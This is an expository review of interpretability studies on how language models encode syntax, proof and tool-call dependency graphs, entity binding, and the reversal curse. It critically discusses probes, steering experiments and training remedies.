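Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, measured the structural probe's success on each of 42 grammatical relations. In BERT-base, the probe did best on fixed expressions and on the auxiliary verb in passives, such as "was" in "was saved". It did worst on relations that join whole clauses, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". Some relations with similar numbers of examples had very different scores, so rarity doesn't explain the differences between relations.

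Distance and variety explain much more. To measure variety, the researchers used a form of entropy that takes similarity into account:

H = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ Σ_y Z(x, y) p(y).

p(x) is how often word x is the head of the relation, and Z(x, y) is the similarity between two words, from 0 to 1. For a relation with two equally common heads, H is 1 bit if their meanings are unrelated and 0 if they are perfect synonyms. H, together with the mean and spread of the logarithm of the distance between the words, explained 74% of the variation between relations in the share of links recovered. Each extra bit lowered that share by about 8 percentage points, and doubling every distance lowered it by about 17, if the logarithm is the natural one. Four other models gave similar results.

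Vigneaux and colleagues interpret the effect of variety as a sign of limited abstraction. If the model represented a relation in the same way for all words, the range of words in it should not matter much. But their score measures only whether the probe finds the link, so the probe could score high on a relation and still confuse it with another type.

### Steps in a proof

The prompts for the five kinds of graph state every link. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (Zhong, He and colleagues, 2026) looked for links that a model has to infer. A DAG (directed acyclic graph) has directed links and no loops. In the paper's main test, the nodes are the statements in a logical proof, and a link runs from each premise to the conclusion it supports. "Fiona is green" and "Fiona is red", for example, support "Fiona is nice".

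The model received the facts and rules and one statement at a time, but not the proof. From the average hidden state z of each statement, linear probes predicted its depth in the proof, its distance from other statements, and whether two statements were directly linked. The last probe used

w · |z_u − z_v|,

which is the same in both directions. The reconstruction therefore took every direction from the depth probe, by pointing each link from the shallower statement to the deeper one.

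The probes did best in the middle layers, around layer 25 of Qwen3-14B. They did much worse when the researchers removed the facts and rules, replaced the hidden states with word features, or shuffled the labels. In one example, the reconstruction included five of the six true links.

However, much of the graph can be predicted from depth alone. In the test set, 90% of statement pairs one level apart are linked, and these pairs account for 82% of all links. A decoder that knew every statement's true depth and linked all pairs one level apart would have an F1 of about 0.86. The controls do not include this rule, so success could mean mainly that the hidden states encode how far along the proof a statement comes, not which premises it rests on.

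Zhong and colleagues also steered Qwen3-4B while it was writing out its reasoning. At chosen points in the text, they nudged the hidden states in the direction that would make the probes' output more like the true proof. They took 121 problems that the model had originally got wrong and 121 that it had got right, and ran each three times:

| Steering after | Correct, originally wrong | Correct, originally right |
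|---|---|---|
| No steering | 47 of 363 | 332 of 363 |
| 384 tokens | 63 of 363 | 331 of 363 |
| 384 and 1,024 tokens | 71 of 363 | 336 of 363 |
| 384, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens | 73 of 363 | 334 of 363 |

This is good evidence that the hidden states the probes read can influence the answer. But the nudges came from the correct proof, so they may have given the model information it did not have. The comparison also did not include random nudges of the same size.

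### Tool calls in an agent

An AI agent often uses the result of one tool call in a later one. For example, it might look up a customer's ID and then use that ID to fetch an order. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (Sun and Kazakov, 2026) treats each such dependency as a directed link. Sun and Kazakov ran Qwen3-32B on simulated customer service tasks and counted a link from one call to another if at least four consecutive characters of the first call's output appeared in the second call's input. Of the 1,129 pairs of calls, 286 were linked.

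They tested several ways to predict the links, again using the AUC, which here is the chance that a true link scores higher than a false one:

| Information | AUC |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels (average) | 0.491 |
| Untrained model's hidden states and position | 0.738 |
| Position of the two calls | 0.792 |
| Names of the tools and distance between calls | 0.823 |
| Surface features: overlapping text, tool names and position | 0.830 |
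| Hidden states | 0.869 |

The score of 0.869 is well above chance, but position alone gives 0.792 because customer service tasks tend to follow the same sequence. Adding the hidden states to the surface features raises the score by 0.039, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.012 to 0.063. The hidden states therefore contain some information that these features lack, but most of the score can be obtained without them.

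The probe's design also limits what that extra 0.039 can mean. Like the linear classifiers that Levy and colleagues tested on word pairs, it receives two vectors side by side, so its score is the sum of a separate contribution from each call. The probe can learn which calls tend to supply values and which tend to receive them, but it cannot match a particular supplier to a particular receiver. Swapping the order of the calls lowered the AUC to 0.724, which shows only that the vectors for suppliers and receivers differ. A larger probe that could combine the two calls scored 0.866, no better than the linear one.

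In another experiment, Sun and Kazakov transplanted hidden states between runs that differed in one link. This slightly changed the probe's output at a later call, but never changed which call the agent made next. The agent can still read the earlier results in its context, so it may not need the transplanted states to choose its next action. Steering changed the answers in the proof experiment, but it was a different kind of intervention, optimised for the correct graph, so the two results don't conflict.

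### How models bind entities to attributes

If a prompt mentions a green square and a blue circle, a language model must bind each colour to the right shape. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, intervened on hidden states and found that models do this by adding matching vectors, called binding IDs, to the hidden states of an entity and its attribute. "Green" and "square" get one ID, and "blue" and "circle" get another. They observed this mechanism in every sufficiently large model of the Pythia and LLaMA families. The IDs form a continuous space, and the model distinguishes two IDs more easily when they are further apart.

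Part of an ID may simply be a position in a list. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) identifies a small subspace that mainly encodes whether an entity or attribute came first, second or third in the text. Changing the hidden states within that subspace changes which attribute the model binds to an entity, such as which object it assigns to "Box Z".

A matching ID is a natural way to store the existence of a link, but it omits the relation and its direction. If "Carl" and "Ana" share an ID, the ID alone does not show whether one employs the other or is the other's parent, or which person has which role. Using a single ID per person also causes a problem in the small graph, where everyone appears in two triples. Ben would need to share an ID with Ana for one triple and with Carl for the other, which would put all three people in one group.

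Position also becomes less reliable as a text gets longer. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) examines how retrieval by position fails as the number of groups grows, and proposes that models also use two other mechanisms. The model can find the answer through the name in the question (the lexical mechanism) or follow a pointer directly to the answer (the reflexive mechanism).

The lexical mechanism works in only one direction. After "Carl employs Ana", the hidden state for "Ana" can include the name "Carl", so the model can use "Carl" to find "Ana" when asked whom Carl employs. The hidden state for "Carl" cannot include "Ana", because a model that reads from left to right has not yet reached that name. To answer who employs Ana, the model has to rely on position or a pointer.

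## Does a model that stores a fact in one direction also hold the reverse?

A language model given "Carl employs Ana" in its prompt can usually answer both whom Carl employs and who employs Ana. But if it learned the sentence in training, it may be able to answer only the first question. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) named this failure and showed how complete it can be.

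### The original experiment

Berglund and colleagues invented celebrities and wrote sentences about them, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Some facts always put the name first and others always put the description first. A third group appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such facts are reversible. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 wordings of each fact and then asked about the one-way facts from both ends:

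| Order in training | Correct, same order | Correct, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When tested in the reverse order, the model gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the training set. Changing the model size or training settings, or using a larger dataset, made no difference.

They also asked GPT-4 about real families. It named 79% of the parents of 1,000 celebrities, including Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. They then gave it the parent from each of the 1,573 pairs it had got right, and it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. Because it had answered all of these pairs correctly in the first direction, the baseline for the 33% is 100%. This is weaker evidence than the invented facts provide, because the researchers did not know how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text.

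Changes to training soon reduced the problem. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once in the normal order and once backwards with the names left intact. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which is trained partly by filling in blanks, reached about 80% accuracy on one reversal task, while Llama scored 0%.

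### Reversing a fact without losing its direction

A model needs to know two things about "parent of": it is not symmetric, and its inverse is "child of". Suppose a model has learned the sentence "Ana is the parent of Ben". Different questions test different parts of this knowledge:

| Question | Answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ana is the parent of whom? | Ben | Recall in the original order |
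| Who is the child of Ana? | Ben | The inverse relation, in the original order |
| Who is the parent of Ben? | Ana | The original relation, in reverse order |
| Ben is the parent of whom? | Not Ana | Direction |

A model that only associates the names Ana and Ben could correctly answer "Ana" when asked for Ben's parent, but it might also answer "Ana" when asked for Ben's child. Good performance on reversed questions therefore doesn't show that a model has kept the direction of the relationship. A model with the reversal curse can avoid naming Ana as Ben's child and still be unable to name his parent.

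### Word order or meaning?

A model might fail on reversed questions because it never learned that "father of" and "son of" describe the same link. Or it might know this but be able to recall names only in the order it learned them. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, distinguished between these explanations by training small GPT-2-style models from scratch on paragraphs about invented families.

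For 500 test families, the text gave each link in one order only, such as "A is the father of B". In the best settings, the models correctly answered more than 95% of questions like "Who is the son of A?", which use the inverse relation but keep A before B. They did much worse on questions like "Who is the father of B?", which use the original relation but start from B. The gap was just as large for symmetric relations such as "friend of", which have no separate inverse to learn. Zhu and colleagues conclude that word order is the main cause.

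Their other evidence is less decisive. For people's jobs, there was no gap between the two directions, but the training text had given those facts in both orders. A diffusion model, which fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, had almost no gap either, though the researchers describe their training of it as immature. The next-token models still answered up to about half of the reversed questions about people, possibly because the sentences in each paragraph came in random order, so B's name often appeared before A's.

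Learning what an inverse relation means is separate from storing facts. When the prompt gave a fact about two new people and asked for its inverse, accuracy was near zero with 2,000 training families and about 95% with 10,000. Zhu and colleagues caution that a model could pass this test by matching names, because the prompt contains so few. With 200,000 training families, accuracy on the stored facts of the 500 test families dropped below 5%, probably because a model of that size could not memorise so many names.

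### Some models learn the reverse

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, found that ordinary next-token training can also produce models that reverse facts. They trained 27 transformers from scratch on 1,000 invented families of ten people. A typical sentence was "Emily Scott Wall husband Curtis Scott Wall", meaning Emily's husband is Curtis. The text stated all 36 links for half of the families but left out every "father" and "mother" link for the rest, and the models had to supply the missing links. None of the remaining relations leads from a child to a parent, so the models had to reverse "son" or "daughter".

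All 27 models learned the training facts perfectly, but some scored below 40% on the withheld parents and others above 98%. The outcome depended on the random starting point and on weight decay, a penalty that keeps a model's weights small. Every model trained with little weight decay failed, and only some of those trained with more succeeded.

A score just below 40% may mean that a model has stored almost nothing about the reverse links. Each question includes the family name, and each family has three fathers, so a model that can identify the fathers but not match them to their children would guess right a third of the time.

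### Three probes

To see how the two kinds of model differ, Kim and colleagues took the hidden states at the end of two people's names, s for the subject and o for the object. They tested three ways in which a relation could connect them:

- **Linear:** a matrix and a constant turn s into the model's final state, as in Hernandez and colleagues' maps for GPT-J.
- **Translational:** s + v ≈ o, where v is one vector per relation, as in TransE.
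- **Bilinear:** sᵀMo is close to 1 if the relation holds and close to 0 if it doesn't, where M is one matrix per relation, as in RESCAL.

The probes were fitted on 125 families and tested on 125 others. A probe that identified only the family and the relation would be right one time in three, because each family has three husbands, three wives, three sons and so on.

In the successful models, the bilinear probe scored above 95% in the middle layers, while the linear and translational probes averaged about a third or less. The translational probe worked only for husbands and wives. In the failed models, all three probes did poorly on average, although the linear probe worked for a few relations in some models.

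The bilinear probe has about 800,000 parameters per relation and the translational probe has 896, which may explain part of the difference in their results. Probe size can't explain why the same bilinear probe succeeds on one group of models and fails on the other.

All the test families came from the half with complete text, and every model could recall that text perfectly in both directions. The failed models therefore contained and used the links that this probe could not read.

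### Transposes and products

A bilinear matrix can represent a relation's direction and also provide its inverse. Suppose Ana is Ben's parent, Ben is Carl's parent, and the vectors for Ana, Ben and Carl are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The matrix for "parent of" then has a 1 in row 1, column 2, for Ana and Ben, a 1 in row 2, column 3, for Ben and Carl, and 0 everywhere else.

Swapping the rows and columns of M gives its transpose, Mᵀ, which has a 1 in row 2, column 1. That entry means Ben is Ana's child, so Mᵀ represents "child of". Multiplying M by itself gives a matrix with a single 1 in row 1, column 3, which means Ana is Carl's grandparent.

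Kim and colleagues tested whether the fitted matrices behave this way. They used the transpose of the "husband" matrix to find wives, and the product of the "husband" and "mother" matrices to find fathers. Both methods worked well in the successful models and poorly in the failed ones.

However, the transpose test adds almost nothing to the ordinary probe result. In the data, the table of husbands is the mirror image of the table of wives. If both fits use the same penalty, the fitting formula turns mirror-image tables into mirror-image matrices, so the transposed "husband" matrix is identical to the "wife" matrix even if the hidden states are random. The sibling test has the same problem, because every pair of siblings is one brother and one sister.

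The product test is more informative. Two accurate matrices can have an inaccurate product, because the result also depends on how much the vectors for different people overlap.

### Changing one fact

If the two directions of a fact are connected, changing one should change the other. Kim and colleagues made 50 edits per model, each giving a woman a different husband. They trained one layer at a time on the new fact, then asked the model to name the new husband's wife and children, and the children's father.

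Both kinds of model learned the new fact almost perfectly. Only the successful ones also changed the related answers, and they preserved unrelated facts better. The bilinear probe's accuracy correlated closely with the success of these wider changes (R² = 0.939).

This correlation doesn't prove that the bilinear structure causes consistent editing. Any two properties that separate the successful models from the failed ones would be strongly correlated, and weight decay may affect both. The edits also worked best in layers 1 to 4, whereas the structure was clearest in layers 6 to 9. Kim and colleagues suggest that edits must be made where the structure is forming.

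The expected changes hold only in this artificial world, where married couples always have the same children. In real life, when a woman remarries, her children's father stays the same. Kim and colleagues also leave open whether large pretrained models contain bilinear structures like these.

### Two separate entries?

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, reached a different conclusion about models that learn to reverse facts through masking. BERT-Large learned the new facts by filling in hidden words, as in its original training. Gemma 3 4B, which reads from left to right, learned them by writing out complete sentences after receiving each one with some words hidden. The training text gave many other facts in both directions, but the tested facts in only one.

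| Test | Hidden words (BERT-style) | Hidden words, then full sentence | First name never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

For the artificial symbols, the researchers trained small models from scratch instead. Ordinary next-token training scored near zero on these tests.

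The last column comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of the training. For "Carl employs Ana", the model could still be given "Carl" and trained to predict "employs" and "Ana", but it would never be trained to predict "Carl" from the rest of the sentence. Reversal accuracy fell to zero without that training.

The same effect can occur in the forward direction. When Coda-Forno and colleagues never hid the second name during training, the model could not produce it from the first, although it had always seen both names together. Masking therefore seems to work by training the model to predict each name from the other, rather than to infer one direction from the other.

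The masked models kept the relation's direction. After learning "femp are more dangerous than glon", they never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp". A simple association between the two words would have produced that mistake.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then looked for a connection between the two directions inside the models. They compared the state just before the answer to a forward question with the state just before the answer to its reverse. The two states were far apart, which they take as a sign that the models store the two directions separately. But one state has to lead to "Ana" and the other to "Carl", so they could differ even if both drew on a single stored fact.

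Next they looked for a consistent difference between the forward state f and the reverse state r. They trained a linear probe to distinguish f − r from the difference between f and the state for another fact. For Gemma, the probe could not distinguish reversals from unrelated facts. For the BERT-style model, it mainly confused reversals with other facts about the same first entity.

### Why the two results can both be true

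A probe on difference vectors can miss a perfectly regular connection. Suppose that four forward facts have the states (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and that a quarter turn always converts a forward state into its reverse. The reverse states are then (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, 0), and the differences are

(1, −1), (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1).

These four differences point in different directions, and each is also the difference between two of the forward states. No probe on the differences could reliably tell reversals from other pairs, even though one matrix converts every fact into its reverse. Coda-Forno and colleagues say they have not ruled out a nonlinear connection, but the example shows that their probe can miss a linear one too. The probe could also miss a bilinear relation between people's vectors, the kind Kim and colleagues measured.

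The two studies also used different data and training. Kim and colleagues trained their models on all the facts about a family together, in 1,000 random orders, so the models often had to predict a father's name after reading his child's. This fits the finding that a model must practise producing a name, but such practice can't be the whole explanation, since the models that failed had it too.

The ablation is strong evidence that a model needs this practice, but weaker evidence that it stores the two directions as separate entries. Editing a fact would be a better test of separate storage. If changing "Carl employs Ana" to "Carl employs Ben" also changed a masked model's answer about who employs Ben, the two directions would have to share something. Kim and colleagues found such changes in their successful models, but Coda-Forno and colleagues did not test for them.

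There is also a theoretical case for shared storage in masked models. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, study a one-layer model that predicts a hidden word A from a visible word B. In this model, B adds

α × Y(A, B)

to the score of A. The attention weight α depends on where the two words are, but the stored evidence Y(A, B) doesn't. Training on one order therefore also strengthens the evidence that the other order needs.

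In experiments with pairs of letters, one-layer masked models trained on only one order got 34% to 56% of reversed cases right, depending on sequence length, while next-token models got none right. The experiments had no relation words, so the models only needed to learn which letters go together. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not explain how a model learns inverse relations or when it wrongly reverses facts.

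### A remedy that adds no facts

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose adding training sentences such as "The name of Carl is Carl" as a remedy for next-token models. These sentences contain no information about who employs whom, but they can change which solution training finds.

A simplified version with two people and no relation words shows how. In this table, each column is a name in the question, each row is a possible answer, and larger numbers make an answer more likely:

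| | Question about Carl | Question about Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "Carl" | 1 | x |
| Answer "Ana" | 1 | 1 |

The fact "Carl employs Ana" requires the 1 at the bottom left. The two name sentences require the 1s on the diagonal. The model needs x to get from Ana back to Carl, but nothing in training directly sets it.

Under the paper's assumptions, training favours tables with a small nuclear norm, a measure of size that tends to be lower when rows and columns repeat each other. Without the name sentences, the diagonal entries can be 0. The norm is then 1 + |x|, which is smallest when x = 0, so the model learns nothing about the reverse. With them, the norm for x up to 1 is

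√(5 − 2x + x²).

This falls from about 2.24 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 1, so the best solution fills in the missing link. Whether the answer is "Carl" or "Ana" then has to depend on the relation in the question. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for a one-layer transformer with any number of pairs. However, they set the reverse relation's vector to the exact opposite of the forward relation's, so the model doesn't have to learn that the two relations are inverses.

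They then fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 100 invented married couples. Training on the forward facts alone gave no correct reverse answers, and adding plain name sentences didn't help. Using a longer form, "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", together with six copies of each forward fact raised accuracy to about 50%.

The model also learned a shortcut from these sentences and sometimes repeated the name in the question, answering that the wife of Bob is Bob. Accuracy was nearly 100% when each name was a single token, but only 10% when names had three tokens. Accuracy also varied with weight decay. It was 12% at a setting of 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45. Since weight decay also favours tables with a small nuclear norm, the theory may help explain why the family models of Kim and colleagues needed it.

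The effect of name length fits an explanation in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025). A knowledge graph embedding such as RESCAL uses the same vector for Ana whether she is the head or the tail. A language model builds one representation of her when it reads her name and another when it is about to write the name, and it may not connect the two. Standard transformers learned to reverse facts when Wang and Sun gave every entity its own single vector, with an MRR between 0.81 and 0.98, but accuracy was 0.0% with two-token names. Names of several tokens do not always prevent reversal, however, since Kim and colleagues' models succeeded with them.

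### Finding the reverse by searching

A model that reasons before it answers can sometimes find a reverse fact without having stored it. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on descriptions of fictional celebrities and trained it to reason about what it had learned. When asked for the free-diver who swam with the Kraken, the model went through the celebrities one by one, recalling each description and checking whether it matched. To find Ana's employer this way, a model would recall whom Ben employs, then whom Carl employs, and so on until it reached Ana.

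A reasoning model that proposes names and checks each one uses every fact in its original direction, so a correct answer doesn't show that the weights contain the reverse. This method improved accuracy, whereas a model without reasoning failed even with 16 attempts per question. But the reasoning model still did much worse than a model with all the facts in its prompt. It often made mistakes when checking candidates, and it could not find a person whose name it never proposed.
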